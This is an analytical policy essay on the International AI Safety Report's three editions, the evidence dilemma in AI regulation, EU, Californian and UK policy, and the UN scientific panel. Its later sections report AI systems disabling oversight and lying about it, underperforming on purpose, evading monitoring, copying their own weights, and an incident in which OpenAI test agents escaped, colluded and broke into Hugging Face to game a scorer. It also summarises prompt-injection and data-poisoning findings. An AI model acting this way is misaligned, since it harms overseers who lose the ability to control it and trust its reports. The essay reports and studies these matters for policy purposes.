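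They also compare calls for evidence about AI with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. The comparison is a fair reason to question motives, and they point out that five of Bommasani's sixteen co-authors had commercial affiliations that the 2024 article did not list. But it does not show that the calls for evidence about AI are wrong. A company can use a sound argument in bad faith, and the case against tobacco rested on deaths that had already happened, whereas there is no such record for the gravest risks from AI.

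The most useful part of their paper distinguishes two types of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding them to release a certain model. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. The reporting duty in the worked example is a process rule.

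They list 15 measures of this kind, including an institute to study AI risks, registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports. By their count, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part by February 2025, while China and South Korea had each adopted three in full and several others in part. The UK and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute. The UK government had said a year earlier that it would legislate once it understood the risks better, but it had passed almost none of the rules that would have helped it understand them.

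Casper and colleagues probably understate the cost of process rules. They say that the harm from making a few extra companies register is practically negligible, which is plausible. Independent assessments of every advanced model would cost more and require qualified assessors, who are scarce. Casper and colleagues also concede that what regulators learn may lead to stricter rules later, but they see nothing wrong with that if the evidence persuades people.

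By June 2025 Bommasani's position was close to that of Casper and colleagues. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "evidence-generating policy", such as disclosure by companies, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm. The two groups still differ in emphasis, with Casper's more suspicious of industry, but neither thinks that thin evidence justifies doing nothing. Both would start with rules that make companies reveal more.

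Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the 2025 report, and Sayash Kapoor, one of its writers, object to how the problem is framed. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they write that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI "is not meaningful", because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. They argue that governments should not base policy on speculative numbers. If they are right, nobody can fill in the first column of the table above.

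A government still has to choose, and if it does nothing it is acting as though the probability were low. Narayanan and Kapoor look for measures worth taking whatever the probability is. They favour resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, over trying to stop dangerous AI from existing. Better protected computer networks, for instance, would also keep out human hackers. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a similar example for biological weapons, where controls on equipment and chemicals would make an attack harder even for someone with a very capable model.

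In the worked example, resilience reduces the £1,000 billion in damage. Suppose the government spends £5 billion on measures that halve it. With a 5% chance of harm and a 50% chance of a timely warning, the expected cost of waiting falls from £25 billion to about £18 billion, including the spending on resilience. Acting now at a cost of £10 billion would still be better. Resilience works best against harms that a country can recover from, such as a wave of cyberattacks. It offers less against an irreversible loss of control.

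### Brussels and Paris

The European Union passed the AI Act, its main decision, in March 2024, two months before the interim report came out, so the Report could not affect it. Independent experts then drafted a code of practice on how developers of general-purpose AI could comply. Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups, and the EU's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, Juha Heikkilä, came from the European AI Office, which oversees those developers. Because the same people were involved in both projects, it is hard to separate the Report's influence on the code from Bengio's own.

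The 2025 report was written for the Paris summit of February 2025 and had a more public role there. In a joint foreword, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, wrote that it "lays the foundation for important discussions" at the summit. They promised to support "bold and ambitious action" to master AI's risks. But less than two weeks later, the UK, which had commissioned the report, and the United States both declined to sign the summit's main statement. The statement was a non-binding declaration, so their refusal changed no law.

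### California

Lawmakers used the evidence dilemma most directly in California. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also asked three academics to advise the state on how to govern advanced AI. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-written the 2023 Carnegie proposal for an international panel on AI safety. Bommasani was a lead writer of the advisers' report, and Bengio reviewed a draft. Three other contributors had also worked on the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

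Bommasani and colleagues built on the 2025 report, quoting its account of the dilemma and adopting its definition of artificial general intelligence as a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They answered the governor's demand for empirical evidence by arguing that evidence should include predictions, computer models, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system fail, as well as harms already observed. They noted that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm, but said that California needed to act anyway, because early decisions about a technology are hard to reverse.

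Like the International AI Safety Report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy does not endorse any particular bill. But it goes considerably further in recommending types of rule, including protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation of models and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It summarises its approach as "trust but verify".

A committee paper from the California Assembly uses the dilemma more bluntly. It describes critics who think the evidence is too limited to justify regulation and fear that early safeguards would stifle innovation. In reply, it quotes the 2025 report's passage on the dilemma, which it introduces as a warning from one of the "godfathers of AI". The first half of that passage supports the critics, since it says that early measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, so the paper's reply evidently depends on the second half.

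Newsom signed a new law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes SB 1047 as the stricter bill. SB 53 is almost entirely process regulation. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, and it extends whistleblower protections.

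The law's stated reasoning also follows the argument for gathering evidence first. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) says that reporting will let the government respond if dangerous abilities emerge, and that smaller companies' models may need further legislation. It cites the California report as evidence that advances in AI could pose a catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reads the law the same way, as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

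The International AI Safety Report therefore entered the debate over SB 53 mainly through the California report, and the people citing it wanted action. Its effect on the outcome is less clear. SB 53 required less of companies than SB 1047 had, so the governor who vetoed the earlier bill might have signed this one without any new evidence. But the evidence dilemma gave supporters an answer to the objection behind the veto, and they could attribute that answer to a report involving nominees from 30 countries.

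### The United Kingdom

The UK, which commissioned the Report, is also the clearest case of a government treating it as part of a plan to wait. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) came out on 6 February, three months before the interim report. In it, the government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, "once understanding of risk has matured". The government said that binding rules introduced too soon could fail to deal with the risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation.

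The government said that developers of highly capable general-purpose AI had the least clear legal responsibilities, while their systems presented some of the greatest potential risk. It doubted that commercial incentives would always match the public good. It also outlined a future law that would apply to the few developers whose models passed a threshold combining computing power with tests of ability.

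It then set demanding conditions for introducing that law. The government would have to conclude that existing safeguards and legal powers were inadequate, and doubt that companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively. It would also need to have found targeted measures that worked, and be confident that a law would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

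The government expected the planned Report to provide some of the understanding it was waiting for. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that its assessment of AI's capabilities and risks would be "underpinned" by the Report and by the work of the new AI Safety Institute. The plan was reasonable, and the government was paying for both projects, but it set no test for when understanding would count as mature. Bengio's team could summarise research but not settle the disputes within it, and in January 2025 they still reported that experts disagreed on several major questions. If maturity required experts to agree, the government could cite the disagreements in each edition as a reason to wait for the next.

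Labour came to power in the UK in July 2024 with a manifesto that pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes how that pledge weakened. In its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, Labour said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". By December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025).

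Ministers softened their position somewhat in the autumn of 2026. They refused to support a proposed ban on developing superintelligent AI but said they were exploring narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). A week later, a government spokesperson warned against assuming that the current rules would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

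In October the UK government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, the UK will have the kind of evidence-gathering power that Casper and colleagues recommended in February 2025.

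*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, calls for much more and lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Several concern evidence. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to models before release, companies do not have to report incidents, and nobody has to verify their safety claims. Companies also have no duty to provide evidence of safety before release. Such a duty is the second of the two arrangements described in the 2025 report. The committee also wants a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

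On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow down the most advanced AI. He said the UK might lose access to the best models, which "would be counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He added that companies develop those models first in the United States and then in China, and that no country could solve the problem with a law of its own.

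This argument differs from the one the government made in 2024, which set a condition that better evidence of danger would, in principle, eventually have met. Such evidence would not make the UK less dependent on foreign companies, so a minister who accepts Reynolds's argument could agree with every finding in the Report and still decide against a law.

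## The updates of late 2025 and the second report of February 2026

Bengio had needed a two-page note to bring the 2025 report up to date before it was published. Later that year his team adopted a more regular approach, publishing two short Key Updates between the full editions. The first, on 15 October 2025, covered what AI systems could do and what that meant for several risks. The second, on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management. In his foreword to the first, which the UK government published, Bengio wrote that AI was moving too quickly for "a single yearly publication to keep pace" and that significant changes sometimes happened within weeks. He also described it as a bridge to the next full edition, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

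### What the Key Updates changed

In January, the International AI Safety Report described inference scaling, which gives a trained model more computing power to work with, as a new way to improve AI whose prospects outside mathematics and programming were unclear. The October update reported that many of the year's biggest gains had come from this method and from rewarding models for solving problems correctly. Building larger models had mattered less. The best systems had gone from solving 41% of a collection of real software problems to solving over 60% in less than a year, and the length of coding task they could complete with a 50% success rate had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours.

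The October update included evidence about open-ended work, which Bengio's note on o3 had lacked. AI agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a realistic customer service simulation, 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, and 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip.

The most important news for policymakers was that three companies added protections against biological weapons during 2025 before finding the dangerous ability that would have triggered them in the 2025 report's example of an if-then commitment. Anthropic could neither establish nor rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold. OpenAI was in the same position with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge to count as an early warning. All three therefore accepted more of the burden of uncertainty than the example had implied. But they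 also released the models, and each decided for itself that its protections were good enough.

The October update added only a few paragraphs on loss of control. In a small number of studies, models had recognised that they were being tested and produced output that misled the testers. The update said this might raise the risk of people losing control of AI systems after release, but stressed that most of the evidence came from laboratories. It did not revisit the disagreement among experts about the risk.

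The updates quote one forecast in calibrated language. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective, a phrase the update defines as 95–100% confidence. The same pages describe an AI system that found 77% of the artificial flaws in a competition run by a US defence research agency. The executive summary of the 2026 report repeats the figure but describes the flaws as "present in real software", without mentioning that they were artificial.

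The November update, also from the UK government, lists new techniques, but it reports that prompt injection still worked about half the time when attackers had ten tries. In this common attack, someone feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards. If each try is independent, a model that resists 93% of single attempts has only about a 48% chance of resisting all ten (0.93¹⁰).

As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts, and some research suggested that the model's size made little difference. Developers had tried to make freely downloadable models "unlearn" harmful knowledge, but people could reverse this by training them on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering out the harmful material before training seemed to hold up better.

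At least 12 companies now had safety frameworks, documents describing how they would test and restrict more capable models. Over half of these frameworks were announced in 2025. Many of the promised measures were voluntary. One study found that companies had kept earlier promises unevenly, doing best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. The report concluded that nobody knew how well the measures worked overall. It also noted "significant disagreement" about whether current approaches were sufficient, but did not say who disagreed or why, although the procedures require it to.

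### A new team and a narrower subject

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, a French research institute, took over as lead writers. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the earlier editions, advised Bengio during the planning and then became consultants. The 33 writers included Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor, who had taken different positions on how much evidence governments should wait for. OpenAI, which was not on the 2025 list of reviewers, was one of the 18 industry reviewers for this edition.

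The 2026 report lists Roel Dobbe, who wrote *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a sharp critique of the 2025 report, among its informal reviewers. It partly addresses his complaint that the writers dealt mostly with technical fixes. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had left out political, legal and social measures, but the 2026 report has sections on the institutional obstacles to managing risk and on building society's resilience.

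Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report, however, to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 report had covered, along with its sections on market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research.

They give several reasons. Careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, which is also where the evidence dilemma is worst. The Bletchley Declaration had singled out risks at the frontier, although it also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy. The UN was also setting up its own scientific panel, which could cover AI's wider effects. Bengio writes that the decision followed "extensive consultation" but does not say with whom.

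The last of these reasons is the strongest. Pouget and colleagues had recommended this division of labour in 2024. The argument from uncertainty fits the contents less well, because the 2026 report keeps a section on deepfakes and other AI-generated content used for crime, even though its introduction describes the evidence on that subject as robust. The topics that remain all seem to be problems that get worse as AI becomes more capable, whether or not the evidence is thin.

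In February 2026, a government that had relied on the 2025 report for privacy or copyright had nothing equivalent to turn to. According to the UN (2026), its panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and will not publish a comprehensive one until 2027. The second report's narrower scope also went against Ciarán Seoighe's 2024 request for more on education, democracy and human rights.

Concentration of power is the oddest omission. In one of the forewords to the 2026 report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists it among the challenges the report reviews, but the report has no section on it. Bengio himself raised it at the launch, in the Transformer interview *Yoshua Bengio*. He worried that companies could use AI to create or preserve monopolies and that politicians could use it against their opponents, and he thought these dangers got too little attention.

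### Capabilities by 2030

Section 1.3, on how AI may develop by 2030, begins with the resources that go into developing it. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year, compared with the fourfold growth estimated in both earlier editions. Better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Bengio and colleagues think such growth is technically feasible until around 2030. By then the largest training run would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, compared with the 1 to 5 estimated in the 2025 report.

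Some of the section's figures are hard to reconcile. Its opening summary says the computing power used for training will grow 125-fold by 2030, but the main text says about 3,000-fold. At a fivefold annual rate, the first figure takes three years and the second takes five, and the section does not explain the difference. It also says that algorithmic progress at the top of the estimated range would cut computing needs by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030, but a sixfold annual improvement would pass 100 within three years.

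The clearest projection concerns coding. AI agents could complete coding tasks lasting up to half an hour with an 80% success rate, and that limit had been doubling every seven months. The launch press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), instead refers to tasks lasting "multiple hours", which matches the lower standard of 50% success.

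If agents could complete half-hour tasks at the end of 2025 and the trend held, they would complete tasks of about an hour and a half by the end of 2026, five and a half hours by the end of 2027, 58 hours by the start of 2030, and about 190 hours, more than a month of full-time work, by the end of 2030. Bengio and colleagues warn that the test tasks are tidier than real projects and that many professions need better than 80% reliability. Progress has since been faster than the trend. By December 2026 AI systems were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which the trend would not have reached until 2028.

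The OECD worked with Bengio's team on four scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What could bring it about | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some hours-long tasks quickly, but is unreliable and needs a lot of human help | Larger training runs stop paying off, or investment falls sharply | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for structured work on a computer | Existing methods bring smaller gains, and investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
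| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks under broad direction | Larger training runs and new algorithms keep working | The growth of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, though mostly not at physical tasks | AI contributes more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

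The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities. The scenarios are an improvement on the "slow", "rapid" and "extremely rapid" progress of the earlier editions, because each describes abilities that people can check. The first, in which AI capabilities remain largely unchanged after 2025, has already proved wrong as written. But because the scenarios describe possible futures rather than expert opinions, a reader cannot tell whether one expert in twenty expected acceleration or half of them did. Bengio and colleagues say only that there is "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely.

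The IPCC does not give probabilities for its emissions scenarios either, but governments can choose to cut emissions, and the panel assesses how much warming or sea-level rise would probably follow from each scenario. The OECD's scenarios describe the outcome itself, which is what a government would most like a probability for.

### The forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and collects predictions, supplied some of the missing numbers. In one of its surveys, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of a set of FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% of them by 2030. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to challenge AI. The best systems scored under 2% when it appeared in 2024 and about 25% a year later. The survey's median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. The experts also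 expected regulation, infrastructure and public resistance to keep self-driving vehicles limited that year.

The most informative forecast comes from a pilot study of whether AI could speed up its own development. Participants estimated the probability that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events of all kinds. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% when they assumed that AI already did better than human researchers on month-long research projects.

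This shows fairly precisely where the two groups differ. Someone who gives an 8% chance of such a speed-up overall, and 18% if AI can do month-long research, must put the chance of AI reaching that level at no more than 44%, because 0.18 × 0.44 is about 0.08. Anyone who thinks a speed-up could also happen without it must put the chance lower still. These figures are group medians, so it may be that no single forecaster held exactly these views. Even so, much of the superforecasters' doubt seems to be about whether AI will manage long research projects, which researchers can test, rather than about what would follow if it did.

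A government could not have learned that from a sentence beginning "some experts". But Section 1.3 does not give the number of experts who made forecasts or how widely their answers varied. The experts are also mostly predicting inputs and test scores, and Bengio and colleagues accept that even a perfect forecast of a test score would leave its practical effects uncertain.

### Loss of control in the 2026 report

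None of these forecasts concerns loss of control. Section 2.2.2, which covers it, gives no probability but does change the definition. The executive summary keeps the 2025 wording, "no clear path to regaining control", while under section 2.2.2 regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose a government could stop a runaway AI system only by shutting down much of the internet. This would count as loss of control under the new definition, because regaining control would be extremely costly, but arguably not under the old one, because there would be a clear path to doing so.

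Bengio and colleagues also add a third factor to an AI system's abilities and tendencies: the environment in which people deploy it. They divide this into how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. This is useful for governments, which cannot easily regulate a model's tendencies but could decide that AI agents may not run a power grid unsupervised. They also cut the list of relevant abilities from ten to seven, no longer listing AI development, cyberattacks and general research separately.

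Most of the new evidence comes from experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one such test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its intermediate reasoning that the task might be a check on whether it would sabotage itself to get deployed. When developers penalised models for such behaviour, some learned to evade the monitoring instead of stopping.

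The results on self-copying were more mixed. In one laboratory study, researchers told a model that certain files were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it copied them to new servers when it had the chance. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and agents still lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI systems at the end of 2025 showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would allow loss of control.

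They also describe ways of reducing the risk. Developers can monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, use some AI systems to oversee others, or make a safety case, a structured argument that a model could not get around its controls. Researchers are also trying to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own, which could then be used as a check on less trustworthy agents. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in 2025, takes this approach, but section 2.2.2 does not mention the connection.

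The sentence about expert opinion on loss of control has changed again. Both earlier editions described three views, but the 2026 report describes only two: some experts find loss of control implausible, and others think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention given its severity. Someone who gives it a 1% chance and someone who gives it 60% now belong to the same group. The new edition explains the sceptics' reasons better, since it says that some doubt AI will ever have the necessary abilities and others trust monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. But it gives less information about how opinion is spread than the sentence in the interim report did.

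### The three editions compared

| | Interim report, May 2024 | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Advisory panel | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI | Risks of general-purpose AI | "Emerging risks" of general-purpose AI |
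| Loss of control means | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some AI agents | AI is outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | AI is outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
| Experts' views of it | Implausible, likely, or low-likelihood but severe | Implausible, likely, or modest-likelihood but severe | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention |
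| Period for that estimate | None given | The next several years, for the middle view | None given |
| Systems of the day | No significant risk | No meaningful risk | Early signs of relevant abilities, but too weak |
| Pace of progress | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Four scenarios for 2030, all plausible |
| Forecasts of the pace from surveys | None in the section on pace | None in the section on pace | Several medians |
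| Page for objections | One, with one member's objections | None | None |

Over three editions, the report became better at describing disagreement about the pace of progress, but not about loss of control. The most likely reason is that pace is easier to measure. Forecasters can predict a test score for 2027 and find out soon afterwards whether they were right, while a forecast about losing control may never be tested, or may be tested too late to be useful. This justifies printing such forecasts with a strong warning, as the report could have done with the survey by Grace and colleagues. It does not explain why the report merged two groups of experts who hold very different views.

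### The United States leaves the list

The official list of advisory panel members for the *International AI Safety Report*, updated on 4 July 2025, names Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce, as the American nominee. Both Key Updates that autumn still gave the number of countries as 30. The abstract of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives it as 29, and the United States is the only country on the July list that is missing from the new one. The lack of a nominee would not explain the omission, because the UK government kept Australia and the Philippines on the July list with a note that it was awaiting their nominations.

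At the launch, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond when journalists asked why. The American government may have objected to the content or simply been avoiding international commitments, as it had when it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. At the Paris summit a year earlier, Vice President JD Vance had said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

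It is unclear what signing would have meant, since panel members only advise. If the Americans disagreed with a finding, they could have asked for a dissenting note under the rules of the *International AI Safety Report*, and others would have learned what they objected to.

The 2026 report loses little evidence from the US government's absence, because many of the report's writers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. The absence matters politically. The US government has the most power over the leading AI companies, and other countries can no longer cite the findings to it as something it helped to produce. The change is easy to miss in the official wording, which refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that stays above 30 only if the EU, the OECD and the UN are included.

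### The launch, the India summit and later editions

Ministers welcomed the 2026 report warmly but promised very little. In his foreword, Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, wrote that a shared understanding of AI would build trust and enable adoption, whereas the ministers' foreword of 2025 had promised action on AI's risks. In his statement to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, Narayan spoke first of better public services and new jobs, and then of keeping people safe.

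Vaishnaw, whose government hosted the summit, discussed the content in more detail. He named tests of models, thresholds for dangerous abilities and if-then commitments as practical approaches, and said that gaps in the evidence must be addressed "alongside innovation". For India and other developing countries, he wrote, AI safety was closely tied to inclusion, and fair access to data and computing power was essential. The report was narrower in scope and no longer had a section on the international gap in AI research, so it left little room for that concern.

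Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties to emerge from the New Delhi summit, but thought such meetings helped countries to coordinate informally. He also said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", that methods of managing risk were improving more slowly than AI itself, and that it was now up to policymakers to act. Clare was more cautious, telling China Daily that policymakers should make it a priority to understand the situation better, whatever their position on particular policies.

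The writers had argued that a yearly report was too slow, but they do not seem to have issued another Key Update after the 2026 report. The Australian government's web page *Second key update* (2025), revised in June 2026, still describes the November document as the second of two. Nobody appears to have announced a third full edition by early December 2026, and Bengio does not promise one in his foreword to the second.

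By then Bengio was also co-chairing the UN's scientific panel, which published the assessment of the incident when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system: its goal conflicts with what they intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. These are the three factors in section 2.2.2.

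## The UN scientific panel and the incidents of 2026 as a test of the report

In August 2025, while Bengio's team was preparing the second full edition of its report, the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts for all UN members. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the 40-member panel. After the General Assembly voted on the panel in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let countries "engage on an equal footing" regardless of their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

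The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. A week later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began the activity that led them to break into another company's systems. Until then, most of the evidence about loss of control had come from laboratories.

### Two assessments with one chair

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statement by the chair of the Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution |
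| Who picks the scientists | The chair appoints the writers, and governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints the members |
| Who settles the text | The chair | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Secretariat | UK government | UN technology office, with staff from two other UN agencies |
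| Publications | Full editions, plus two Key Updates in 2025 | Annual reports and briefs on single topics |

Pouget and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments help shape the text of a UN assessment, but the General Assembly chose something closer to the Bletchley arrangement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. Governments influenced the panel by appointing its members, who serve in a personal capacity.

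Those members come from 37 countries, according to the panel's first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Eight are from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. None of the interim report's writers was affiliated with an institution in either region. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The United States is not on the list of countries behind the 2026 safety report, and the two American panel members do not make up for that absence because they do not represent their government.

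The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI. The panel also treats the misuse of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate when it concerns the military, so its work will offer little help to a government worried about AI in weapons.

Having both bodies has advantages. The UN panel can cover jobs, privacy, languages and children's rights, which allowed Bengio's team to concentrate on risks at the frontier. The panel also has a standing mandate, while the International AI Safety Report depends on the UK's willingness to keep hosting it.

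But the two reports are not independent, because Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the 2026 report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. A minister who finds the same conclusion in both should not treat the second as separate confirmation. The UN panel also has less room for detail. It discusses loss of control mainly in one paragraph of a chapter on agents, while the 2025 report had ten pages on the subject. If the International AI Safety Report ended, nobody would be producing that longer treatment for governments.

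### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finished its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, less than five months after the February vote, in time for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to the report's web page, its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report is due for a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

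The panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreements. Like Bengio's team, its members use no fixed terms for likelihood. They say that they broadly agree with the findings and that no member has to endorse every point, but their report has no page for recording objections.

The UN panel's preliminary report lists seven example areas in which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including economy-wide productivity, jobs, biological and chemical attacks, and whether governance measures work. Loss of control is not on the list, although experts disagree about it at least as much. The panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more agency, without saying how large the risk was to begin with or who doubts it. The preliminary report describes no groups of experts on this question, whereas the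 interim International AI Safety Report described three and the 2026 report two.

The panel handles disagreement much better in its chapter on economics. It gives forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It also cites a large survey in which economists' median forecast for US productivity growth was 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to about 2% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement was between people who assumed the same rate of AI progress but differed about how the economy would respond.

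Researchers could study loss of control the same way, by asking experts how likely it would be at several stated rates of progress. The answers would show how much of the dispute comes from disagreement about timelines. Neither body has reported such a survey.

The panel also adopted the evidence dilemma but left out the 2025 report's point that early measures may turn out to be unnecessary. In the panel's version, governments must either decide now with too little scientific grounding or wait until it may be too late. Elsewhere the panel writes that the shift to AI agents "demands action", which is strong language for a body that is not supposed to prescribe policy. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Guterres also urged leaders at the launch to act without delay, saying the cost of waiting was rising.

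### What happened that summer

OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both companies had reviewed the 2026 report before it was published.

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

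A flaw in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible to complete. They looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place the check the agents were trying to defeat.

The investigation concentrated on one week in July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. The researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and gave much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

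The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its own assessment on 21 September, less than four weeks after METR's. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* traces the activity back to May and says that no human directed the individual steps. The panel says the incident shows that capable agents can pursue goals that conflict with what people intend, and that greater capability can help them find loopholes and hide what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, or estimate how likely one is or when it might happen. The panel adds that neither this uncertainty nor the fact that the activity stopped is evidence that people will stay in control.

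### A security failure or a sign of misaligned goals

The UN panel offers two explanations. The first, which it calls the "default interpretation", is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The second, which it considers more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide it.

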